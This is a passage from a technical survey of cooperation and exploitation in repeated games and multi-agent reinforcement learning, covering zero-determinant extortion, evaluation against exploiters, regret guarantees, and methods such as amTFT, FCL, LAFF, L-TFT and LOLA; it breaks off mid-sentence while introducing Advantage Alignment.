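In 2012, Press and Dyson found that a single player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) writes the relation as αvᵢ + βvⱼ + γ = 0. The player needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy is four probabilities of cooperating, p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), one for each outcome of that round, with the player's own move written first. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant, after a step in their proof.

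An extortionate strategy enforces

vᵢ − P = χ(vⱼ − P), with χ greater than 1

so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the co-player's. With χ = 3, one strategy that does this has the probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. A co-player that always defects gets 1 a round, and so does the extortioner. A co-player that always cooperates gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. The co-player can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. As *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) recounts, Press and Dyson pointed out that its best reply is to cooperate always, which gives the extortioner more than R.

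An extortioner is therefore safe and unbeatable, and its co-player gains nothing by defecting, but the extortioner exploits anyone who cooperates. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and get 1 each, because only those payoffs satisfy the relations that both enforce.

Zero-determinant strategies also include equalizers, for which α = 0 and the relation fixes the co-player's payoff. With the probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, a player holds its co-player to exactly 2 a round, so the co-player gains nothing by either defecting or cooperating.

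Extortion succeeds only if the co-player gives in, and people may refuse. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that when Hilbe and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory, extortionate strategies subdued human players but earned less than generous ones, and people cooperated only half as often with extortioners. The 2015 paper disputes that generosity earns more and suggests that the earlier subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn. The length of the game probably matters a good deal, because people need time to discover that resisting an unyielding program earns them less than giving in.

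A fair agent must meet a stricter standard than making defection unprofitable. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) called a strategy a partner if it is willing to share the payoff R and no co-player can get more than R from it, and a rival if no co-player can outscore it. For players who remember one round, these payoffs give the following conditions.

- A partner has p(CC) = 1, p(DC) ≤ 1.5 × (1 − p(CD)) and p(DD) ≤ 1 − p(CD). It must limit how readily it forgives a defection, or exploiting it would pay.
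- A rival has p(DD) = 0 and p(CD) + p(DC) ≤ 1. It never offers cooperation after mutual defection, because a co-player could take advantage of the offer.

The extortioner is a rival but not a partner, because its p(CC) is below 1. The forgiving version of tit-for-tat is only a partner, while tit-for-tat itself, with probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, is both.

Mistakes spoil this combination. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 instead of 3, and another accident can leave them both defecting. Murase and Baek (2020) called a strategy a friendly rival if it cooperates with a copy of itself despite occasional mistakes and can't lose to any opponent. A strategy that remembers only one round can't do both. Their example remembers three, which lets a player recognize its own mistake, accept one punishment for it and return to cooperation.

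In larger groups, the rival's caution can prevent cooperation. Ueda proves that a strategy called Imitate-If-Better is unbeatable in the public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The strategy copies the highest earner whenever another player earned more than it did. A free-rider always earns more than a contributor, so the strategy stops contributing the first time another player doesn't contribute, and it never starts again. Ueda cites other work that found strategies for the same game that are unbeatable and also achieve mutual cooperation.

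### Ten rounds under six measures

The following table applies the definitions to a ten-round game whose length both players know. A best-responding co-player is one that maximizes its own return.

| Measure | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the pair, with a copy of itself | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Own return against a fixed defector | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Own return against a best-responding co-player | 0 | 27 | 10 |
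| Most that a co-player can finish ahead | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Co-player's gain from its best response over always cooperating | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| External regret with a copy of itself | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The ranking differs in each of the first three rows. With copies, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat tie for first. Against a fixed defector, always-defect wins. Against a best-responding co-player, tit-for-tat is far ahead of the other strategies, because the co-player cooperates for nine rounds and defects only in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. The co-player gets 32 and tit-for-tat gets 27.

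A fixed defector is also the worst co-player for each of these strategies, so the second row measures safety. The third row measures how well a strategy does against a co-player that maximizes its own reward without aiming to harm the agent. The two rows would be the same in a zero-sum game, where a co-player can gain only at the agent's expense. They can differ in a mixed-motive game, so the designer has to decide which co-player is more likely.

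### Tests of trained agents

A neural network's policy isn't a short list of probabilities that researchers can check against a condition, so they have to put it in a game with other agents and record what happens. The easiest measure is the return in self-play, which the experimenter already has from training. Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves score well, but the score doesn't distinguish unconditional cooperators from reciprocators.

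Testing with held-out co-players, which the agent never met in training, is more informative. Agents do better on this test if they can tell willing partners from unwilling ones. According to Du and colleagues, one approach is to prepare a policy for each of several types of teammate and classify a newcomer by its actions. Such an agent should do well as long as newcomers resemble the types it knows. But someone has to build the test co-players, and the results depend on how varied they are.

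In practice, researchers have often tested algorithms against few kinds of co-player. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, surveyed experiments on two-player repeated games and found that most new algorithms had been tested against only one or two others. In their own, much larger comparison, they scored algorithms by average reward, distance from the security value, regret and convergence to equilibrium. Ordinary Q-learning, which treats the co-player as part of the environment, outperformed many newer, more complicated algorithms. A theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will earn high reward against the co-players it meets.

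A more thorough test is to freeze the agent and train a new co-player to exploit it. Because the agent no longer changes, the co-player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and it may find weaknesses that no one thought to test for with a fixed set of co-players. The test requires a new training run for every agent and every game, and usually several, since a single run may get stuck on a poor strategy.

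An agent's score depends on the reward used to train the exploiter. An exploiter trained to maximize its own return looks for a best response, and a competent one should learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat until the last round. An exploiter trained to reduce the agent's return should become a constant defector. Tit-for-tat would score 27 against the first and 9 against the second. If the first exploiter learns badly, it may also settle on constant defection, and the experimenter would then report 9 instead of the correct 27. Poor learning may also explain why an exploiter fails to find a weakness.

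Freezing also hides weaknesses in how an agent learns. Powers and colleagues cite a strategy by Chang and Kaelbling that exploits algorithms that improve their policies in small steps. An agent that keeps learning after release could be vulnerable to this strategy even if every frozen copy passes the test.

The Melting Pot benchmark suite offers a standard set of held-out co-players. In each test scenario, the agents under test, called the focal population, play a game with frozen agents they never met in training, called the background population. The score is the average return of the focal agents, who are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Once the background agents exist, running a new method through the scenarios takes little compute, and laboratories can compare their results.

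The score rewards groups that cooperate among themselves and adjust to unfamiliar background agents. It also rewards exploiting those agents, because their returns don't count. Suppose a single focal agent plays ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a background of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. Always-defect gets 50 from each cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while tit-for-tat gets 30 from everyone. If cooperators make up more than four ninths of the background, always-defect has the higher average. An experimenter could detect this exploitation by also reporting the background agents' returns. The background agents are also frozen, so they can't learn to exploit a new method's weaknesses.

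### Why averages hide the worst case

An agent's average score over test co-players depends little on how it does against rare ones. Suppose nine of ten co-players use tit-for-tat and one always defects. Over ten rounds, always-cooperate averages 27.0 and tit-for-tat averages 27.9, although the defector exploits always-cooperate in every round and tit-for-tat only in the first. If only one co-player in a hundred always defects, the averages are 29.70 and 29.79, a difference that would be too small to distinguish from noise in most experiments.

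Exploiters may be far more common outside the laboratory than in the test. If players can choose whom to play with, defectors will seek out an agent that keeps cooperating, so an agent that meets one defector in a hundred players during testing may later meet mostly defectors.

Powers and Shoham ran a tournament in which 11 algorithms played each other for 200,000 rounds in a large collection of games, and they averaged the rewards from the last 20,000 rounds. Their algorithm did better than the others against every opponent except itself. The fixed bullying strategy did better against their algorithm, because it always yielded to the bully and gave away the more profitable outcome in games such as Chicken. Although the algorithm has a proof of safety and an excellent average reward, an opponent that refuses to adapt can still exploit it.

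Reporting only the worst result would be no better, because always-defect would rank first. A fuller report would include the average return with willing partners, the lowest return against any co-player, and what each of those co-players earned. It would still cover only the co-players that someone thought to include or managed to train.

### What theory can guarantee

In zero-sum games, a worst-case guarantee is easy to state, and recent work has reduced the winnings a player must give up to get one. A player who uses the safest strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game can't lose on average, but may also win nothing from a weak opponent. A player who learns from experience can win an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but risks losing an amount that grows with √T. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that limits the expected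 loss to a constant and still wins in proportion to T when the opponent's play is exploitable. The algorithm starts close to the safe strategy. Whenever that strategy looks like a poor choice, the algorithm restarts its learning and doubles the weight on what it learns. It needs to see only the results of its own actions, but it can learn only about actions that the safe strategy plays with some minimum probability.

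Parts of this result carry over to games that aren't zero-sum, but they don't help with cooperation. The algorithm bounds external regret, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would almost always defect.

For general-sum games, which include all mixed-motive games, researchers haven't agreed on what the guarantee should be. Much of the game-theoretic literature uses exploitability. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) defines it as the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when the players are in equilibrium. If a player's strategy for the whole ten-round game counts as one choice, a pair of always-cooperate players has an exploitability of 40, a pair of tit-for-tat players 4, and a pair of always-defect players 0. Despite its name, exploitability describes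 a combination of strategies and does not measure how one agent would fare against an unfamiliar one.

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no agent can be guaranteed to cooperate with every adaptive partner. In their model, Alice knows the payoffs of a repeated game but not Bob's strategy. She wants to do as well in the long run as the best of a few fixed strategies would have done against him. This is trivially impossible if Bob punishes one wrong move forever, so they assume that he is forgiving. This means that whatever has happened so far, if Alice settles on one of these strategies for good, her long-run average payoff is the same as if she had played it from the start.

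The proof uses a game in which each player picks one of N options and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If Alice's algorithm eventually settles on an option, it fails against a Bob who plays at random until she has probably settled and then plays only the option she was least likely to settle on. She gets about 1/N a round but could have had 1 by choosing that option. If her algorithm never stops exploring, it fails against a Bob who predicts how long she will try each option and starts matching it only after she has probably moved on, even though he would have matched any option she stayed with.

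Some algorithms may either settle or go on exploring, so the general result combines the two cases. For any algorithm and N ≥ 3, some forgiving Bob leaves Alice with

adaptive regret ≥ ½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten options, the bound is about 0.32 out of a maximum payoff of 1, and it approaches one half as N grows. The game contains no temptation to defect, so the difficulty arises even without a conflict of interest.

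This Bob is an odd partner, however, because he has to know Alice's algorithm completely and uses that knowledge to frustrate her. For algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes don't, his strategy may be impossible for a computer program to carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed against every partner that a program can implement. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of success against every possible partner, but it implies little about partners who adapt for sensible reasons. Loftin and Oliehoek propose considering only such partners, for instance those who use the simplest strategy that is best given their beliefs about Alice.

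Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use a different restriction in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares a player's total reward with what the best alternative strategy would have earned, given how the co-players would have reacted to it. Two tit-for-tat players in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fail the external-regret standard, but their Repeated Policy Regret becomes negligible per round.

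Liu and colleagues then prove that no algorithm can keep this regret low unless the alternative strategies do not change too quickly from round to round and neither those strategies nor the co-players have perfect memory. Most of their positive results assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially. A co-player that never forgives violates this assumption. So does exact tit-for-tat, because a single defection changes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

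The theorem for one of their efficient algorithms, which minimizes a simplified version of the regret, assumes that co-players react very little to past play. With two players, the history can change the probability of any co-player action by at most a factor of 8/7. A co-player that defects 20% of the time after cooperation could then defect at most about 23% of the time after a betrayal, so it would barely reciprocate. Another algorithm allows much sharper reactions, including a version of tit-for-tat that occasionally plays the wrong action. It requires co-players to remember only a fixed number of rounds, keep some minimum probability on every action and change their strategies slowly.

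In experiments, players that minimized the new kinds of regret reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the Stag Hunt, but exploitation isn't a problem in those games. The theory also requires co-players to be forgetful or slow to change, and a determined exploiter has no reason to be either.

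## Policies that cooperate until they detect defection

Tit-for-tat is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player can see a defection as soon as it happens. In a game such as Harvest, an agent cooperates by moving around the orchard for hundreds of steps and leaving certain apples alone, so a single step to the left could be part of cooperating or of defecting. Reciprocity in such a game requires a policy for cooperating, a policy for withdrawing cooperation, and a rule for deciding when a co-player has defected.

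Agents could in principle learn these policies by playing each other, but often they don't. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of selfish agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent remembered one round, which is enough for tit-for-tat and for win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice whatever the co-player did, so that the game was no longer a dilemma. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) identifies two cooperative equilibria for such learners, neither based on tit-for-tat. One is based on win-stay, lose-shift and the other on grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. But mutual defection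 is also an equilibrium, and selfish learners tend to settle on it.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built reciprocity into the agent by hand. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), is for an agent that can train in the game beforehand but then plays it only once with an unknown co-player, so it has to punish defection within that one game.

Training consists of two separate self-play runs. In one, each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each agent receives only its own reward, which produces a defecting policy.

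During play, the agent compares each of the co-player's actions with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the co-player's place. It then estimates what the co-player gained by the difference:

d = Qⱼ(s, actual action) − Qⱼ(s, cooperative action)

Here Qⱼ(s, a) is the discounted reward that co-player j can expect if it takes action a in state s and both agents follow the cooperative policy from then on. A harmless detour gives a d of about zero. If d is positive, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It picks k so that

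Vⱼ(cooperation throughout) − Vⱼ(k steps of mutual defection, then cooperation) > m · d

where Vⱼ is the co-player's expected discounted reward and m is a safety margin greater than 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and without discounting, a co-player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator (5 − 3) and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection (3 − 1). With m = 1.5, the co-player must lose more than 3 points during the punishment, so k is 2. A co-player that defects once gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have got by cooperating.

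Against a co-player that always defects, the amTFT agent cooperates every third round. Over ten rounds the agent earns 6 and the defector 26, compared with 9 and 14 when the agent plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat waits for the co-player to cooperate before forgiving it, while amTFT forgives after k steps whatever the co-player does. In a long game, the amTFT agent averages 0.67 a round, which is below its security value of 1, so amTFT is not safe in the sense defined earlier. It does make defection unprofitable, because the defector averages 2.33 and could have had 3 by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge the repeated losses and suggest raising m after each punishment.

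They also prove that, under certain conditions, a co-player with full knowledge of the game does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. From every state, permanent mutual defection must reduce the co-player's return by more than d*/γ, where d* is the largest gain available from a single deviation and γ is the discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, so γ must exceed one half. The proof also requires exact policies and values, and assumes that defecting is a best response for the co-player during a punishment.

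Neural networks provide only approximations, so the working version of amTFT tolerates some apparent defection. To estimate d, the co-player's gain from defecting, the agent simulates two batches of games from the current state, one starting with the co-player's actual action and the other with the cooperative action. It adds up these estimates over time and punishes only when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more false alarms but leaves more small defections unpunished.

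### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two games. In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 grid where coins appear in either player's color. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents under each reward scheme and averaged rewards over 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. The table shows the average reward of the strategy in each row.

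| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A co-player facing amTFT earns 65 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so it has an incentive to cooperate. Against an unconditional cooperator, it would earn 41 points more by defecting. But a defector can still partly exploit amTFT. The defector earns 32 points against amTFT but only 2 against another defector, and amTFT earns 16 points less against a defector than another defector would. Defectors can also partly exploit the policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

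The tournament also included a grim strategy that defected permanently once the co-player departed from the expected cooperative action. When paired with a copy of itself in Coins, it earned 2, no more than the defectors did. This is probably because two cooperative agents can take different routes to the same coin, and the grim strategy treats an unexpected route as defection. amTFT avoids this mistake because it judges an action by what the co-player gained from it.

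The second game was a version of Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so the best joint result is to keep the ball in play. The evidence for amTFT is less consistent in this game. According to the paper's summary, a co-player gains 2.5 points by cooperating with amTFT rather than defecting, but in the full tournament results cooperators and defectors both earn −4 against it. The same researchers later ran another tournament with the same trained agents and found an advantage of 2.6 points for cooperating.

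In the most demanding test, a new agent trained against a frozen one and could learn to exploit it. In Coins, learners trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to take its coins, and those trained against a defector also learned to take every coin, though more slowly. Learners trained against amTFT learned to cooperate, and both sides earned more as a result. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat this in Pong but found the learning algorithm unstable, so the result comes from only one small game.

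### Judging a co-player by one's own reward

An agent can't use amTFT if it can't see what its co-player is doing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed that the agent watch only its own reward. It follows the cooperative policy while its average reward is above a threshold and the defecting policy otherwise:

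threshold = (1 − q) × average reward with a cooperator + q × average reward with a defector

Both averages assume that the agent cooperates, and q sets how lenient the agent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, q = 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85. A constant defector quickly pulls the agent's average below that threshold, and from then on the agent defects and gets 1 a round. In a long game, the agent therefore reaches its security value against such a co-player, which amTFT doesn't. To restore cooperation, a co-player has to bring the agent's average back up, for instance by cooperating while the agent defects. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

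They prove that in the long run, cooperating with such an agent pays more than pushing its average below the threshold. But a co-player can still exploit the agent by defecting in just under 5% of rounds. This keeps the agent's average above 2.85, so the agent goes on cooperating and the co-player gets about 3.1 a round. The margin that protects against false alarms is also the amount a co-player can take from the agent without being detected. The proof assumes that each pair of policies has a stable long-run average reward that doesn't depend on where the game starts.

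Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in a fishing game. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other's moves. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across the lake and becomes worth 3 to the other agent. Agents using the method cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped giving defectors the full benefit of cooperation.

A policy that detects defection from its own rewards can take a long time to notice a defector. In a version of Pong modified to show this, an agent that conceded a point lost 20 points with probability 0.1, rather than 2 points every time. The expected loss was the same, but an agent could concede several times before losing any reward. The table gives the results for games of 1,000 steps. A strategy's loss against a defector is measured relative to what another defector would earn in its place.

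| | Ordinary Pong: loss against a defector | Ordinary Pong: co-player's advantage from cooperating | Risky Pong: loss against a defector | Risky Pong: co-player's advantage from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward threshold** | 4.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| **amTFT** | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, the reward threshold did about as well as amTFT and took much less computation. In the risky game, a co-player did better by defecting against the reward threshold. amTFT still performed well there because it responds to the expected effect of an action, whether or not the loss has occurred yet.

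### Equilibrium between learning algorithms

The agents described so far finish learning before they meet. If agents keep learning after release, each owner is choosing a learning algorithm, and may choose one that exploits another owner's. A set of algorithms is in learning equilibrium if no player can raise its long-run average reward by switching algorithms, whichever game in a given class they are playing.

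Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, constructed such an equilibrium for symmetric games, which stay the same if the players swap places. As it plays, their algorithm, FCL, estimates how to maximize the sum of all players' returns, how much each player could gain by defecting, and how the others could hold a defector's return down. FCL agents rotate the roles in the sum-maximizing plan from one episode to the next, so that everyone gets the same return on average. In one of their test games, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 10 points and the cooperator loses 3. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each a round, whereas each would lose 1 point a round if both always cooperated.

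When a player defects, the others punish it for K episodes:

K = (return from defecting − return from cooperating) / (return from cooperating − return when punished), rounded up

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, K is 2/2 = 1. A constant defector then alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. This tie is enough for an equilibrium, but it gives a selfish learner no incentive to prefer cooperation. Jacq and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same tie, and they found that adding one more punishment made FCL significantly more robust.

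In four matrix games and four grid games, two standard selfish algorithms never averaged a higher score against FCL over 20 runs than another FCL agent did. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a selfish Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to share. But these results depend on every player seeing the others' actions and rewards, and on FCL agents knowing in advance when their teammates will try random actions, so they don't mistake exploration for defection. The proof allows only one player to deviate at a time.

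### Refusing to reward a bully

FCL always aims at the same cooperative outcome, so it can't benefit when a co-player offers something better. Algorithms that learn a best response can, but they also give in to bullies, as Powers and Shoham's algorithm did. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, tried to combine flexibility with resistance to bullying.

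The LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) algorithm works through a list of strategies, starting with those that might earn the most. It tries to learn a best response, then to bully the co-player, then to enforce a fair split, and finally to secure its maximin value, returning to best-response learning between these stages. It moves on whenever its average reward falls clearly short of the current target. The fair split is the enforceable outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. If LAFF finds that even its best response would earn less than a chosen fair amount, it stops accommodating the co-player and plays its part of the fair split, punishing the co-player if needed.

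In the game of Chicken described earlier, a player who dares gets 4 if the other yields, the yielder gets 1, and both get nothing if both dare. The fair split is to take turns daring, using a public coin flip, which gives each player an average of 2.5. Against a player who always dares, LAFF still dares on its own turns, which are half the rounds. The bully then averages 2, less than it would get by taking turns, so bullying is unprofitable. But LAFF averages only 0.5, half of what it would get by always yielding.

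DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two results about LAFF, each with high probability. First, LAFF's average shortfall per round from a suitable benchmark becomes negligible against three classes of co-player: those with limited memory and fixed policies that allow LAFF a fair reward, those that learn a best response to LAFF, and any adversary that would not earn more than its fair share when LAFF plays its maximin strategy. Second, if the fair split is enforceable, a bully with limited memory and a fixed policy can't average more than its fair share in the long run.

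The theorem applies to two players who know both reward functions and share a public source of randomness, but not to a bully that adapts its policy to LAFF. In numerical tests against a pool of strong algorithms, however, LAFF was in learning equilibrium with itself.

LAFF also exploits some co-players. In Chicken, against a co-player that best-responds to LAFF's past moves, it learns to dare every time and get the 4 points. DiGiovanni and Tewari count this as a success because they want an agent that adapts to its co-player, but someone who wants agents to treat willing partners fairly would disagree.

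### Punishing a different algorithm

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) study a game in which each agent's owner submits a learning algorithm and receives the average reward it earns as a payoff. Their method, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), trains one policy to maximize a welfare function (the sum of rewards in their experiments) and another to minimize the co-player's reward. It uses the second policy to punish a co-player whose algorithm is not learning to maximize the same welfare function.

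The agent sees only the co-player's actions, so it has to infer the algorithm behind them. At the end of each 20-step episode, it compares how well two models fit the co-player's recent behavior. In the first, the co-player uses the expected cooperative algorithm with some unknown rate of exploration. The second is flexible enough to fit almost any behavior. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent punishes the co-player for one episode. A cutoff between 0 and 1 determines how clear the evidence must be.

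Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs the same test on itself and acts selfishly only when it expects to pass. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, L-TFT eventually reached full cooperation with a copy of itself and with this exploiter, which apparently learned to expect punishment. Over a shorter period of 4,000 steps, the results depended on the cutoff. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. L-TFT's payoff comes first in each cell.

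| L-TFT's cutoff | With a copy of itself | With an exploiter that assumes a cutoff of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (punishes on weak evidence) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.95 (needs strong evidence) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The suspicious version punishes the exploiter heavily but loses reward to false alarms when it plays its own copy. The lenient version does better against its copy but loses to an exploiter that knows the cutoff. When each owner could choose among several cutoffs, and one could also choose an exploiter, the equilibrium gave the L-TFT owner −1.23 and the other owner −1.08. So L-TFT remained somewhat exploitable in the short run, though both owners did much better than under mutual defection.

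Because L-TFT tests for a particular learning algorithm, it might punish another developer's agent that cooperates but learns in a different way. Clifton and Riché found a mild form of this problem in Coins, where there are often several equally short paths to a coin. They had to treat actions with nearly equal values as interchangeable to prevent false detections.

### What these methods require

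All these methods require the co-player's rewards to be known, although an agent that uses the reward threshold needs them only in training, to learn its cooperative policy. An amTFT agent needs them to calculate the co-player's gain, and it needs a simulator to estimate future rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried replacing the simulator with a learned model in Coins. Cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so their play provides no data on what taking one is worth. A second round of training, in which one agent sometimes departed from cooperation, gave a usable model, but it still maintained cooperation less efficiently than simulation did. Clifton and Riché call known rewards perhaps their most restrictive assumption, because the agents' owners might misrepresent their goals to get a better deal.

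Detection must also be reliable, since a false alarm makes an agent retaliate against a partner that did not defect. Most of the methods have a setting that trades missed defections against false alarms. FCL has no such setting, because it treats any uncooperative action outside the agreed exploration times as a defection.

The agents must also agree on what cooperation is. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the total in the same way. In FCL, agreement comes from symmetry, while Clifton and Riché hope that owners will settle on a welfare function before they deploy their agents. If two owners choose different welfare functions, each agent may treat the other's cooperation as defection.

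Apart from LAFF, every method here trains its cooperative mode on the sum of the agents' rewards. The switching rule protects the agent from exploitation. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider the sum reasonable for symmetric games and note that a designer can replace it with another objective without changing the rest of the method.

In an asymmetric game, threats can fail to sustain the outcome with the highest total reward. In Escape Room, the total is highest when one agent pulls the lever and loses 1 point so that the other gains 10. The agent at the lever can get 0 by doing nothing, so in the FCL formula its return from cooperating (−1) is lower than its return when punished (0), and no number of punishments would keep it pulling the lever. To sustain cooperation, the two agents would have to take turns or share the 10 points, and maximizing the sum of rewards gives them no reason to do either.

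## Training that takes account of how others learn

Methods such as amTFT have reciprocity built in by hand. Opponent shaping, another line of research, keeps the agent selfish but trains it to account for how its own behavior changes what the co-player learns, whereas ordinary learners treat the co-player as fixed.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

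Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its co-player has cooperated and with probability q after its co-player has defected. In a long game without discounting, a co-player that cooperates once gives up 1 point now and gains 2(p − q) points in the next round. The co-player therefore benefits from cooperating only if p exceeds q by more than one half. If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens in one case out of eight, and in the other seven the co-player learns to defect.

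The agent has no reason to raise p either. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction c of the rounds, whatever the agent does, the agent's average reward is

V₁ = −2 + 2c − [cp + (1 − c)q]

The expression in brackets is how often the agent cooperates. With c fixed, raising p or q lowers V₁, so the agent reduces both until it always defects. Making p larger than q would help only if the co-player learned from it, and the agent's calculation omits that effect. When both players learn this way, each removes the other's reason to cooperate. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of these naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost the same as permanent mutual defection.

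### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), adds the missing effect. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, such as the weights of a neural network, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted returns. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest, which is the gradient ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return as it will be after the co-player has taken one naive learning step of size η:

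V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

For a small step, this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. The agent differentiates it with respect to its own parameters, including their effect on Δθ₂, and gets the update

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the co-player's policy would affect the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the co-player learns. Their product favors changes that lead the co-player to learn something useful to the agent.

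The example with p, q and c shows why this produces tit-for-tat. The co-player's average reward is V₂ = −2 − c + 2[cp + (1 − c)q], so its incentive to raise c is 2(p − q) − 1, which increases with p and decreases with q. Suppose p, q and c are all one half and η is 1. The naive term is −0.5 for both p and q. The added term multiplies the agent's gain from raising c, 2 points per unit, by the change in the co-player's incentive, which is +2 per unit of p and −2 per unit of q. This gives +4 for p and −4 for q. The totals are +3.5 and −4.5, so the agent becomes more willing to cooperate with a cooperator and less willing with a defector.

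In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents that could calculate these gradients exactly played tit-for-tat with each other 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round. Agents that estimated the gradients from sampled games played it 66% of the time and averaged −1.17. In Coin Game, their version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of color.

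LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that push ahead expecting the other to give way, and *COLA* (2022) describes this behavior as "arrogant". In Chicken, where someone has to yield, this behavior can lead to repeated collisions.

### Advantage Alignment

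The second derivatives in LOLA's update take a lot of computation, and estimates of them from sampled games are noisy. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived a simpler rule by assuming that the co-player learns to maximize its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ₂), where Q₂ is its expected return from that action. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence its co-player by changing the returns from the co-player's actions.

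The rule uses advantages. A player's advantage at step t is the return it can expect after the actions taken at that step, minus the return it could expect on average from the same state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

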